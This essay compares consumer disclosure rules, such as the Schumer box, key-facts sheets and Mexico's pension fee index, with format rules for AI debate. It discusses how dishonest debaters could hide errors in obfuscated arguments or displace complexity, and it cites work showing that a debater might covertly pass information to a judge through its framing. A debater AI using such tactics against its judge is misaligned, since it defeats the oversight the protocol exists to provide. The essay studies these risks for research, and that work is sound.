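# Mandated standardization of consumer products as a precedent for format rules in AI debate

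## What consumer format rules and debate rules try to do

A format rule prescribes how a seller must present or structure a product's terms, or how a debater must present or structure the steps of an argument. Governments write format rules for credit cards, loans and other consumer products because a seller can hide a high price in a complicated contract. AI safety researchers write them for AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. They worry that a dishonest debater can hide an error in a complicated argument. Consumer regulators have decades of experience with format rules, with mixed results. That record may be useful to debate designers, who have theorems and a modest number of experiments to go on.

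### Why complicated terms can pay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lending someone $1,000 for a year on a credit card costs the issuer $150 in total. A plain card would charge 15 percent interest and nothing else. A rival issuer advertises 10 percent and puts a $25 late fee in the small print. Half of its customers pay late four times a year, so each of them pays $100 in interest and $100 in fees. The other half pay on time and owe only the interest. The rival collects an average of $150 per customer and breaks even, like the plain issuer. But a shopper who compares headline rates takes the 10 percent card, and if she is one of the late payers, she pays $200 for a loan that would have cost her $150 on the plain card.

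*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed that the textbook account of hidden prices fails once enough shoppers don't think about the fee. In that account, rational shoppers assume that any hidden price is high, so sellers with decent terms reveal theirs, and the plain issuer hardly needs to advertise the trap. Suppose the plain issuer does advertise it, and the late payers learn from the advertisement. They can now set up automatic payments, a nuisance worth perhaps $10 to them, and keep the 10 percent card at a total cost of $110, which is still less than $150. The advertisement has helped the shoppers and cost the rival its fee income, but it has brought the plain issuer no customers.

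Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". In the simplest version of their model, firms keep hiding the fee when α × p > e, where α is the share of shoppers who overlook the fee, p is what each of them pays in fees, and e is what it costs a shopper who knows about the fee to avoid it. In the card example, α × p is 0.5 × $100 = $50 and e is $10, so the fee stays hidden. Adding competitors or making advertising free would not change that.

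Real card offers look much like the invented one. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, analysed more than 1.3 million offers that US households received between 1999 and 2016. Over 90 percent showed late fees, penalty interest rates or over-limit fees only on the back pages, usually in small type, while low introductory rates almost always appeared in large type on the front. Households with less education received more offers of this kind, even after the researchers controlled for income and credit score. Their letters also used simpler language on the front pages and harder language on the back. A borrower short of cash might sensibly prefer a card that delays its costs, but an issuer trying to attract that borrower would have good reason to print the delayed costs clearly.

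*Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) models a firm that chooses how much effort shoppers must spend to process its product information. The firm may do better by letting shoppers learn part of the truth than by confusing them completely, if they learn enough to keep buying but still make mistakes.

### Four kinds of consumer rule

The mildest consumer rules standardize only how a product's terms are presented. A disclosure box, such as the US Schumer box for credit cards, is a table of key terms whose content and layout are set by law. A key-facts document is a short standard document that summarizes a financial product before purchase. Either rule leaves the $25 late fee in place but prescribes where it must appear. Gabaix and Laibson were doubtful about such rules for bank accounts, which carry too many separate fees for a single number to sum up, and they expected little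 from larger print alone. Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler warn in *When Disclosure Works Too Well* that disclosure that does change people's decisions can serve some consumers much better than others.

A regulator can also prescribe an official index, a single cost or risk figure that every seller must compute by the same formula, so that shoppers have one number to compare. That number depends on what the formula assumes. The rival's card comes out at 10 percent if the formula assumes punctual payment, but at 20 percent if it assumes four late payments a year.

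A fee cap acts on the price itself by setting a legal maximum on one fee, a group of fees or an interest rate. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of Singapore, which limited what hotels could add to the cost of an international phone call, but they thought such rules were often counterproductive. *Browsing versus Studying* makes a case for caps based on shoppers' limited attention. A shopper can study a few complicated contracts in full or glance at the headline prices of many. A cap on the secondary terms makes glancing safer, so she compares more offers and sellers have to compete harder for her.

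The most intrusive kind of rule is product standardization, which fixes the terms of the product itself or the number of versions a seller may offer. If the law allowed credit cards to charge only interest, the interest rate would be the whole price, but customers who preferred another arrangement could no longer get it.

### How AI debate works

People who train AI systems usually reward answers that look good to a human judge. That works less well as the systems take on tasks whose results the judge cannot check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to help the judge.

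1. Two AI systems, the debaters, see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, and training strengthens the behaviour that won.

The proposal depends on the hope that, in step 3, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and the judge gets reliable answers to questions the judge couldn't answer alone. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

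In one of their examples, with numbers filled in here, Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million. (There are 78,498.) The judge cannot count them, but the rules require Alice to state how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to her total. Since the total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime. The smaller claims into which a debater breaks a larger one are called sub-claims.

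Irving and colleagues also prove a general version for idealized players. A judge with a realistic time limit can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one answer and its supporting evidence. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is believed to be far larger. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real debaters are imperfect and human judges are not algorithms.

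The prime-counting debate works because of its format. Alice must answer in figures that add up, Bob must pick a half, and neither may change the subject. Designers have tried or proposed many other format rules. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes early experiments in which the judge saw only short verified quotations from the text under discussion. In prover-estimator debate, one debater produces sub-claims and the other must put a probability on each. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes this kind of debate as its model. A format rule is one part of a debate protocol, which is the full set of rules for who speaks when, in what form, and how the judge decides. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) formally defines a protocol as two sets of permitted strategies plus a procedure for settling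 the outcome.

Irving and colleagues tested a very strict format. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about what a pixel showed. With six pixels, competition between the debaters raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The experiment is weak evidence about arguments in ordinary language, where statements are not guaranteed to be true.

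It also leaves aside the problem of obfuscated arguments, which the prime-counting example avoids by assuming that Bob knows which half is wrong. An obfuscated argument is a false argument, usually a long one, whose flaw neither debater can find with feasible effort. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false and still have to guess which step to attack. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update*, drawing on their work on debates between people.

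### Matching the roles

The debater corresponds to the seller, and the judge to the shopper. Sellers and debaters know more than the people they address, and they choose how to present what they know. A late fee on the back page corresponds to a bad step deep inside a long argument. The regulator corresponds to the protocol designer, who writes the rules before anyone argues. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also distinguishes the designer from the judge, though it notes that one person may fill both roles. It separates the parts of a debate that a designer can change from those that a designer generally cannot.

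The comparison between consumer products and debate fails on the incentive to expose flaws. The plain card issuer gained nothing by teaching its rival's customers about the flaws in the rival's card. A debate is zero-sum by design, so a debater gains whenever it successfully exposes a flaw in its opponent's case.

Experiments comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for a wrong answer, give some idea of how much an opponent helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three such studies. Judges were less accurate under consultancy when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the evidence. A shopper reading an offer letter alone is in a position much like that of the judge in a consultancy. However, Buhl and colleagues observe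 that debate's gains came where debaters had information the judge lacked, and had not carried over to settings with little or no such gap. Nor does a reward help an opponent who cannot find the flaw in an argument, which is the problem that obfuscated arguments create.

The other difference is that judges do not bear the loss from their own mistakes. Cardholders who pay late are billed for it, and they can learn from the bill. Ru and Schoar cite research in which cardholders' fee payments fell by about 75 percent over four years as they learned. A judge who accepts a false argument gets no such bill, and the loss falls on whoever later relies on the AI system. A fee cap therefore has no exact counterpart in debate. The closest is a limit on an argument's length or number of steps, and the harm to measure is the rate of wrong verdicts.

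### Displacement and re-optimization

If a regulator caps the late fee in the card example at $10, late payers will pay $40 a year in late fees, and the issuer's average late-fee income will drop from $50 to $20 per customer. To break even again, the issuer needs another $30 per customer. It could raise the advertised rate from 10 to 13 percent. The late payer's total would then fall from $200 to $170, and more of the price would be in the rate that shoppers look at. Or the issuer could keep the advertised rate at 10 percent and add a new $60 charge that the same inattentive half of customers will incur, which would bring the late payer's total back to $200.

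Displacement is the movement of cost, complexity or deception from the part a rule fixes to a part it leaves free. Both of the issuer's responses move some cost, but only the new charge hides it again. Re-optimization is the change in sellers' or debaters' behaviour once they have adapted to a rule. Gabaix and Laibson expected a good deal of it, as shoppers gradually learn to avoid a given fee and firms devise new ones. Their open question was "how quickly the fog returns".

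A test that ignores how sellers will respond can rank two remedies in the wrong order. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated a market in which two sellers set a markup and choose how confusingly to describe their fees, and a language model buys from them. On a fixed set of offers, a buyer with a calculator chose an optimal offer 84.00 percent of the time, against 68.57 percent for a buyer who saw verified total payments. Ning then worked out which prices and descriptions would suit the sellers against each buyer. In the equilibrium worst for consumers, the buyer with verified totals had a surplus of 53.06 in the simulation's units, against 32.92 for the buyer with a calculator. That advantage is uncertain, because the difference ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the game again. The simulation is stronger evidence that accuracy on fixed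 offers is a poor guide to results after sellers adjust than that verified totals are better for buyers than calculators.

Debate theorists apply a demanding standard to the same problem: honest play should be a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) meets this standard, so a debater cannot gain by adapting to the rules dishonestly. Guarantees of this kind concern the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can satisfy the rules, win with a correct answer, and still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, this freedom lets a debater pass the judge information about a matter outside the question. They show that this is possible, but not that trained debaters do it.

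The open question is whether fixed, checkable formats would remove complexity from debates or move it to whatever the format doesn't cover. No published work appears to have examined the consumer record directly for an answer. The closest is the UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research problems that includes how the economics of disclosure bears on debate, and whether limiting the form of a message could make a manipulative AI system reveal more. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply economists' tools for designing incentives to AI agents, including systems that hide their abilities. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* suggests that a mediator could screen debaters' arguments in the way that courts keep some relevant evidence from a jury because it is likely to mislead. The comparison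 with consumer rules is therefore an untested analogy. Sellers' past behaviour can suggest where to look for displaced complexity in a debate, but only experiments with debaters who have had time to adapt can show whether it occurs.

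## Disclosure boxes and key-facts statements

Disclosure boxes and key-facts documents do not limit what sellers charge, so these documents can lower prices only by changing what shoppers do. A regulator makes every seller show the same terms, under the same names and in the same place. A shopper who has found the late fee on one offer can then find it on the next without reading the rest. Since reading takes her less effort, she compares more offers and gives price more weight. Expensive sellers lose customers until they cut their prices.

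Disclosure can stall early if a rule fixes the terms but leaves the layout to sellers. Peruvian law required banks to produce key-facts documents, but each bank designed its own. One bank put the annual percentage rate, the standard yearly measure of a loan's cost, in the tenth row near the centre of the page, while another put it at the top left.

Even with a perfect layout, the shopper has to estimate her own costs. A disclosure box would print the invented card's interest rate and late fee close together, but she would still have to predict how often she will pay late and do the multiplication.

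### The Schumer box

Charles Schumer, then a congressman from Brooklyn, first wanted to cap credit card interest rates. In 1985 his staff called banks around the country to compile a list of low-rate cards, and by his account some 40,000 people wrote in for a copy. By 1987 he had accepted that Congress would not pass a cap and turned to disclosure. Most of the 2.4 billion card offers then reaching Americans left out basic cost information. The Fair Credit and Charge Card Disclosure Act of 1988 required issuers to list their rates, fees and other main costs in a table, which soon became known as the Schumer box.

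Card interest rates fell in the following years, and Schumer credited competition. Harvey (2014), in *Opening Schumer's Box*, replies that interest rates in the wider economy were also falling, so nobody can say how much the box contributed. Issuers meanwhile earned record profits, which Harvey attributes partly to practices the Act did not restrict. Issuers offered more low introductory rates, which look good in a table but can be raised later, and added fees for balance transfers, cash advances, foreign transactions and payments by telephone. Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, told a Senate committee in 2007 that the average card agreement had grown from about one page in 1980 to more than thirty.

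This looks like displacement, but the evidence shows only the order of events. Harvey has no comparison market without a disclosure box, and card fees might have multiplied anyway as issuers took on riskier customers. Issuers attributed the longer agreements to disclosure rules.

Regulators later tried to improve the box. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, reviewed documents from four large issuers. The average document required an eleventh-grade reading level, though nearly half of Americans read at an eighth-grade level or below. Offer letters, which put more of their information in tables, required only a seventh- or eighth-grade level. The Federal Reserve then hired a research firm to redesign the disclosures through several rounds of interviews. Interviewers asked which debt a payment would reduce first on a card with a transferred balance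 at 0 percent and new purchases at a higher rate. Fewer than half of the participants answered correctly, even though the box in front of them gave the answer. The Federal Reserve concluded that the new designs were "unlikely to be helpful" to people who did not understand how credit cards work.

Congress nevertheless added more disclosures in the CARD Act of 2009, including one on how long it takes to pay off a debt with only minimum payments. Harvey thinks the Act's direct restrictions worked better than its disclosures. He argues that 25 years of card disclosures were weak because lawmakers wrote them for a "generic man" and relied on anecdotes and tiny samples. One of the tests behind the 2006 review had twelve participants.

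His remedy is to let issuers tailor disclosures to a customer's race, gender and other characteristics, which fair-lending law discourages them from even recording. This relies on issuers wanting their customers to understand the price. Ru and Schoar found that issuers sent more offers with back-page fees to less educated households, which suggests that some would use the extra information to hide the price.

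### Choices made under laboratory conditions

The best evidence for a fixed layout comes from an experiment in *Information Disclosure and Demand Elasticity of Financial Products* (Giné, Martínez Cuellar and Mazer, 2017). The researchers recruited 600 people in Peru and 1,071 in Mexico, many of them on low incomes, and assigned each a profile, such as a borrower who takes a 12-month loan and misses one payment. Participants had ten minutes per round to pick the three best products for that profile, usually from a set of five, and earned more for correct answers. In one round they used the banks' own brochures, and in another they used a simplified sheet, designed by the researchers with the national regulator, that put each term in the same place for every bank. The researchers added key figures to any brochure that lacked them, so the brochures and sheets differed mainly in layout.

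In the loan sessions, 65 percent of participants chose the cheapest loan when they used the simplified sheet, compared with 42 percent when they used brochures. Participants were also more sensitive to price with the sheet. A loan that cost 1 percent more was about 3.2 percent less likely to be their first choice, compared with about 1 percent less likely with brochures (price elasticities of demand of −3.19 and −1.04).

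That difference would matter to a lender because, by a textbook formula, a seller maximizes profit by setting its markup, as a share of the price, equal to 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. An elasticity of −1.04 gives a markup of 96 percent, and −3.19 gives 31 percent. Lenders do not face exactly these elasticities, because real borrowers do not choose from five offers in a quiet room. But if borrowers in the market reacted even partly as the participants did, overcharging them would become much less profitable.

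Several of the experiment's results bear on how to write a format rule. In Peru, the key-facts documents that banks had designed themselves did no better than brochures. In Mexico, a table comparing five loans worked as well as the simplified sheet, but a table with the same few terms for ten loans did no better than brochures. Stating the total cost in pesos instead of as a percentage raised the share of correct loan choices by 8 percentage points. A glossary, text messages and phone calls with advice had no effect on loan choices.

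For savings accounts, the sheet barely helped, with the share of best choices rising from 32 to 34 percent. The Mexican version left out the total yield, which may explain the small effect. In Peru, where the sheet included the total yield, participants became more responsive to it.

Shortening a disclosure document may not change what people choose. In 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a summary prospectus of two to four pages, which mutual funds could send to investors in place of a full prospectus that sometimes ran to hundreds. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of the summary on 186 administrative and technical staff at Harvard. Each participant divided two imaginary $100,000 portfolios among real funds and was paid about $100, with the exact amount depending on how one of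 the portfolios performed. Participants given the summary spent less time deciding than those given the full prospectus, but chose funds with similar fees and past returns.

Both groups mishandled sales charges. A sales charge may be tolerable for an investor who holds a fund for ten years, but it is very expensive for one who sells after a month. Participants who would hold their portfolios for only one month still paid 2 percentage points more in charges than they needed to. That choice would be justified only if they expected their funds to beat the cheapest ones by an annualized 24 percentage points.

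The Mexican loan sheet gave borrowers the total they would repay in pesos, whereas the summary prospectus listed the charges and left investors to work out their effect over one month. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results, although fund investors, unlike borrowers, also had to consider uncertain returns.

### Disclosure in ordinary life

Results were much weaker when the information arrived by post. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure*, Adams, Hunt and colleagues (2019) ran five randomized trials with 124,000 customers of UK savings providers. They picked savings accounts because the right choice is unusually clear. In four of the trials, the customer's own provider offered a comparable account at a higher rate. Switching within a provider took about 15 minutes, and the average potential gain was $190 in the first year. On average,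 the disclosures raised the switching rate from 8.7 to 9.5 percent.

Switching depended on where the information appeared and how much effort it took to switch. A box on the front page of an annual statement added 1.9 percentage points to switching, while a box on the back of a letter about an upcoming rate cut had no measurable effect. Within the front-page trial, customers who saw only their own provider's best rate switched more often than those who also saw competitors' rates. The largest gain came from a form the provider had already filled in, which the customer only had to sign and post back. It added 9 percentage points to a base switching rate of 3 percent, even though the control group had received the same information about rates.

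Follow-up surveys in two of the trials suggest why the boxes had so little effect. About 40 percent of respondents did not remember the statement or letter. Most who remembered it had skimmed it or stopped after the first page. More than half of all respondents did not know that their provider offered a better rate, which the disclosures were meant to tell them.

A field experiment in Brazil had a different result. For *Reading the Fine Print*, Ferman worked with a credit card company that offered customers plans for repaying their balances in instalments. The company normally advertised a low monthly payment and put the interest rate in a footnote. Ferman randomly varied the rate offered to 19,690 customers and whether it appeared in the footnote or in large type. Demand for the plans fell as the rate rose in both cases, with an elasticity of −0.713 for the footnote and −0.880 for the large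 type, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of these borrowers could apparently judge the cost even when the rate was in a footnote. The offer came with their credit card statement, when they already had to decide how much to pay, which may have helped.

Differences in attention are the most obvious reason the key-facts sheet achieved so much more in the laboratory than the UK disclosures did by post. Giné and colleagues paid people to sit down and compare loans, whereas the UK providers wrote to customers who had other things to do. But the studies also differ in country, product and task, and marking a loan on an answer sheet takes less effort than moving savings, so attention need not account for the whole gap.

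The other reason is that the offers in a laboratory do not change when participants become better at comparing them, and no salesperson is in the room. For *Financial (Dis-)Information*, Giné and Mazer sent trained auditors posing as customers to financial institutions in Ghana, Mexico and Peru. Staff volunteered less than a third of a product's total cost and rarely offered the cheapest product. A clear sheet may not help much if the customer sees it after such a conversation, and Peruvian banks did not have to provide theirs until the customer had taken out the product. Giné and colleagues also cite cases of firms changing their fee structures to undermine disclosure reforms.

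The UK and Brazilian field trials do not fill this gap, because the companies sent out what the researchers had designed, and nobody measured what the companies would have done under a permanent rule. Adams and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to weaken any part of a disclosure that the rule leaves unspecified, and the failure of their own back-page box shows that a small change would be enough.

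The whole task of a judge in AI debate is to read the arguments, so the judge is closer to a laboratory participant than to a saver who throws away a letter. The poor results of the UK disclosures are therefore only a weak reason to expect a fixed argument layout to fail. The missing response from sellers is more worrying, because debaters in training will also re-optimize.

### Unequal effects

Some of these studies found the largest gains among people who were worst at choosing without help. In the key-facts experiment, the elasticity with brochures was about −0.8 for participants who failed a simple question about interest and −1.2 for those who answered it correctly. With the simplified sheet, it was −3.0 and −3.2, so the proportional gap almost closed.

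In Brazil, the customers whom the card company rated as high-risk, about a tenth of the total, hardly reacted to an interest rate in a footnote (elasticity −0.172). They reacted much more when the rate was in large type (−0.929). At the highest rate, 11.89 percent a month, large type reduced the share who took a plan from 5.7 to 2.9 percent. Ferman estimated that prominent disclosure lowered this group's default rate by only about a third of a percentage point, and the estimate is statistically compatible with no effect.

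Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler found a case in which a clearer format widened the gap between poorer and richer participants. More than 3,500 people chose among three $100 gift cards as part of their pay. The cards differed in their fees and in how soon the money became available. Some participants had to click to see the terms, others saw them as a block of text, and others saw the key terms highlighted. But when one card was clearly the best, highlighting reduced mistakes and narrowed the gap.

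When participants had to choose between quick money and low fees, highlighting moved the richer ones towards the cheaper, slower cards. It did not have the same effect on the poorer ones, who became more likely than the richer ones to pay for speed. Some of their choices implied annual interest of more than 200 percent. In follow-up experiments, participants still chose immediate access when the fee took 40 percent of the card's value.

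Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler suspect that a prominent choice between cost and delay makes people who are short of money think about the shortage, and that this narrows their attention. Poorer participants reported more financial stress after seeing the highlighted terms, and the most stressed did worse on a later mental task. But the poorer participants may have understood the terms and needed the money. Someone facing eviction might sensibly give up $40 to have $60 today. The researchers doubt that such needs explain the whole pattern, and the stress results give them some support, but the choices alone don't show whether participants decided badly or urgently needed the money.

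The gift-card results conflict less with the key-facts experiment than they first appear to. Each participant in Peru and Mexico had a profile that made one loan the cheapest, so the task had a right answer. The format helped weaker choosers most there too. A clearer layout can help people find the best option when there is one, but it can't be relied on to improve their choices when the options involve real tradeoffs.

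### The argument over mandated disclosure

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the American legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, is the best-known argument that mandated disclosure fails as a general method of protecting people. They argue that legislators choose disclosure because a story of someone's misfortune creates pressure to act, and few people object to more information. A person who receives notices from every bank, shop and website cannot study them all, and each new one makes the others easier to ignore.

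Ben-Shahar extended the argument to newer, better-designed disclosures in a 2017 review for Jotwell, an online law journal. He reviewed an experiment that Enrique Seira, Alan Elizondo and Eduardo Laguna-Müggenburg ran with a Mexican bank, using data on more than 160,000 cardholders. Heavily indebted customers received their own interest rate in prominent type, an estimate of how long repayment would take, a comparison with similar customers or a warning against overconfidence. The disclosures had almost no effect, but the repayment estimate led to more defaults. Customers who learned they were riskier than average cut their debt a little, while those who learned they were safer than average borrowed more.

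Ben-Shahar concludes that a regulator can simplify a document but not the decision it informs. A borrower who wants to reduce her card debt needs to know about other lenders, her future income and her other bills, none of which fits in a disclosure box. He adds that many people borrow at high rates because they are poor, and already know that they owe too much.

The Mexican results are less conclusive than he suggests. As Adams and colleagues point out, it is not obvious that a heavily indebted person should pay off a credit card faster, and in another study, prompts to do so led people to incur overdraft fees. Unchanged debt therefore does not clearly show that a disclosure failed. But the UK savings trials do not have this problem, since most customers could have earned more interest with very little effort, and the effects were still small.

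The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that much of the record they criticize concerns badly timed information in formats that sellers designed. Peru's bank-designed documents failed in the same experiment in which a regulator's standard sheet succeeded. A rule can also set when the customer receives the sheet. In a post on the key-facts study, the World Bank recommends giving it to customers early in the sales visit, letting them compare several sheets on one screen, and sending mystery shoppers to check that sellers comply. Following the example of the UK return form, a rule could also make the better choice easy to carry out at the moment of reading. Even Harvey accepts that disclosure is valuable in other fields, such as prescription drugs.

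This reply is convincing for a fairly narrow set of decisions, where the customer is already choosing, the options are few, and one figure captures most of what matters. The critics have the stronger case on complicated decisions and on letters to people who are not shopping. Giné and colleagues showed that a standard sheet can make people more sensitive to cost, but none of the experiments tested whether sellers then charge less.

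## Official summary figures for cost and risk

The disclosure experiments did not show how sellers respond once buyers can compare costs more easily. Some evidence comes from Mexico, where the pension regulator, CONSAR, began promoting an official index of pension fund fees in July 2005. An official index saves shoppers the arithmetic that a disclosure box leaves to them, but sellers can set their prices with the formula's assumptions in mind.

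### Two pension fees and one index

Mexico replaced its pay-as-you-go state pension with individual accounts in 1997. Contributions equal to 6.5 percent of a worker's salary go into her account, and she chooses an approved private fund to manage it. CONSAR, the pension regulator, restricted investments so tightly that Duarte and Hastings (2012), in *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms*, found no significant differences between the funds' returns. Workers therefore had little besides fees to compare when choosing a fund.

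Funds could charge two fees. The contribution fee came out of each new contribution, but funds quoted it as a percentage of salary, which made it look small. If a worker contributes 6.5 percent of salary, a fee of 1 percent of salary takes 15.4 percent of the contribution. The balance fee took a percentage of the worker's accumulated savings every year. In June 2005 Banamex, the fund with the most accounts, charged 1.70 percent of salary and no balance fee, while Inbursa charged 0.50 percent of salary and 0.50 percent of savings.

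Different funds were cheapest for different workers. Someone who had stopped contributing paid no fees at Banamex. Many Mexicans stopped contributing at some point, because they moved between formal jobs, which carry pension contributions, and informal ones, which do not.

Competition had not brought fees down. On average, funds took 24 percent of each contribution, even though some sold the same investments to self-employed savers for much less. In June 2006, Banorte Generali charged self-employed savers only 0.40 percent of their balance, while employees paid that fee plus 19.5 percent of every contribution (Duarte and Hastings 2012, *Online Appendix*).

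CONSAR's index combined the two fees in three steps:

1. Take a hypothetical worker with a given salary, balance and length of membership.
2. Project her savings over a fixed period at the fund's current fees, assuming a return of 5 percent a year after inflation.
3. Find the balance fee that would leave her with the same savings if the fund charged no contribution fee.

The index is the answer to step 3. CONSAR used a 25-year period in step 2 until July 2005, when it cut the period to one year. A fund takes the contribution fee once, when the money arrives, but it takes the balance fee every year the money stays. A 25-year projection therefore gives the balance fee much more weight than a one-year projection does.

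The shorter period raised Banamex's index from 0.80 to 3.49 and Inbursa's from 0.67 to 1.53. Inbursa went from fourth place to first, although neither fund had changed its fees. CONSAR also made funds print a table of the index on the front page of every account statement. Anyone switching funds had to sign a form saying they had seen and understood the table.

Under the one-year formula, cutting the contribution fee by 1 percentage point lowered a fund's index by about 2.07 points, while raising the balance fee by 1 percentage point added only about 0.98. So a fund could cut the contribution fee by 1 point, raise the balance fee by about 2.1 points, and keep the same index. Under the 25-year formula, the same two changes would have raised the index by roughly 1.5 points.

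Suppose a fund charges 1.6 percent of salary and 0.4 percent of the balance, and then changes these rates to 0.6 and 2.5 percent. The table shows one year's fees, in pesos, for three invented workers.

| Worker | Salary | Balance | Fees before | Fees after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor with modest savings | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,800 | 1,850 |
| Contributor with larger savings | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2,400 | 5,600 |
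| Worker who no longer contributes | 0 | 50,000 | 200 | 1,250 |

The first worker pays about the same as before, because the one-year formula is in effect based on someone whose salary is about twice her balance. The worker who no longer contributes pays an extra 2.1 percent of her savings every year and gets nothing in return. Even the first worker will lose from the change as her savings grow.

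### How workers used the index

Funds normally applied for fee changes in November, and the changes took effect 60 days after approval. The months from July to December 2005 therefore show how workers reacted to the new index while fees were largely fixed.

Workers reacted at once. The median switcher moved to a fund two places worse in the index ranking before July 2005, but to one two places better in the following six months. The new fund typically charged less on contributions and slightly more on balances. Duarte and Hastings also estimated how much each move would cost the worker by retirement, in days of current wages. The median move added 17.7 days' wages to a worker's costs before the change and saved 4.8 days' wages after it. But a quarter of switchers still chose funds that would cost them at least 72 days' wages more than their old ones.

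People who never held a formal job during the three-year study made no contributions, so they had no reason to care about the contribution fee. Yet they too moved to funds with lower contribution fees and higher balance fees. The median change in expected cost went from a rise of 9.5 days' wages to a fall of 19.4 for switchers who were always in formal work, but from zero to a rise of 0.7 for those who never were. Former high earners without formal jobs made the same mistake, so a lack of education probably does not explain it.

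Over the whole period after July 2005, 63.6 percent of switches went to a fund with a lower index, up from 40.4 percent before. However, 22.9 percent of switches in that period went to a fund that had a lower index but that Duarte and Hastings expected to cost the worker more. The index still helped more switchers than it misled, since the share of switches that lowered the worker's expected cost rose from 41.6 to 55.9 percent.

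After the change, workers were more sensitive to the index. Before it, a fund whose index rose by 1 percent lost about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of its demand among switchers. Afterwards, most funds would have lost between 0.9 and 1.5 percent. Workers' response to their own expected costs stayed close to zero throughout.

### How the funds responded

In early 2006 and again in early 2007, funds cut their contribution fees and substantially raised their balance fees. The index fell sharply, as it would have if funds had been competing on price.

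Duarte and Hastings calculated the most profitable fees for each of 15 funds, assuming its rivals' fees stayed the same. With the 25-year formula and workers' earlier preferences, every fund did best with no balance fee and a contribution fee of between 1.2 and 1.9 percent of salary. With the one-year formula and workers' new preferences, every fund did best with no contribution fee and a balance fee of between 1.5 and 3.4 percent. Changing the formula alone was enough to reverse the incentive. The model is a simplification. It predicts the direction in which most funds moved, but real funds changed their fees much less than it predicts, and Inbursa did not change its fees at all.

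The new fees were profitable largely because few people switched. Only about 10 percent of account holders changed funds in a year. Duarte and Hastings estimate that being out of formal work for more than two months cut the odds of switching in a given month by more than 80 percent. Savers without formal work paid no contribution fee, so a fund could earn more from them only through the balance fee. The lower contribution fee improved the fund's place in the table and attracted people still in work.

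This was displacement within the index, because both fees counted towards the published figure but one was given too little weight. Measuring the harm this did requires comparing fee levels. The switching figures are not enough, because a worker can move to a cheaper fund than her old one while the funds as a group become more expensive for her.

### Whether the gains survived

Duarte and Hastings compared workers' expected costs under the fees of June 2005 and December 2007. Across all account holders, expected costs fell by 13.5 percent. Among people who switched funds, expected costs for the lowest-paid quarter rose by 43.5 percent for women and 50.2 percent for men, while those for the other three quarters fell by between 13.9 and 21.8 percent.

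These figures fit poorly with the claim in the paper's abstract that the funds' response "erased gains from the policy". The introduction uses the milder word "mitigated", as does Hastings (2014), in *Privatizing Social Security*, a later summary of the research. "Mitigated" fits the numbers better because average costs fell. The total can fall even if costs rise by a large percentage for people who pay little in pesos.

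Even so, the losses were widespread. Poorer workers seldom switch, so the lowest-paid quarter of switchers covers roughly the same pay range as the lower-paid half of all workers. Many of them lost more than they gained.

The 13.5 percent fall in fees also cannot all be attributed to the index, because the calculation compares two dates and includes no similar market that lacked an index. Several new funds opened between those dates, which may have pushed fees down. The fall was also modest compared with what seems to have been possible. In earlier work on the same market, Hastings, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson estimated that fees would have been about 60 percent lower if the funds' salespeople had not influenced how workers weighed price and brand.

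In March 2008 Mexico abolished the contribution fee and allowed funds to charge only a percentage of the balance. A fund could no longer offset an increase in one fee with a cut in the other, and workers could compare prices without a formula. But the reform did not restore the position of people who had stopped contributing. In June 2005 three of the largest funds, with nearly half of all accounts, had charged no balance fee, so members who were not contributing paid neither fee.

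### The EU's key information document

Mexico's index combined two fees on nearly identical funds. The European Union attempted something harder with its key information document, which has been compulsory since January 2018 and can be at most three pages long. It covers packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs), which include investment funds, some life insurance policies and complicated derivatives. EU rules prescribe formulas for cost, risk and possible returns.

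The main cost figure is the "reduction in yield", the amount by which costs lower the annual return. If an investment would earn 6 percent a year before costs and 4.5 percent after, the figure is 1.5 percent. As in Mexico, the time period matters. An entry charge of 3 percent lowers the annual return by about 3 points for an investor who leaves after a year, but by only about 0.3 points for one who stays for ten. The original document therefore showed the figure for several holding periods.

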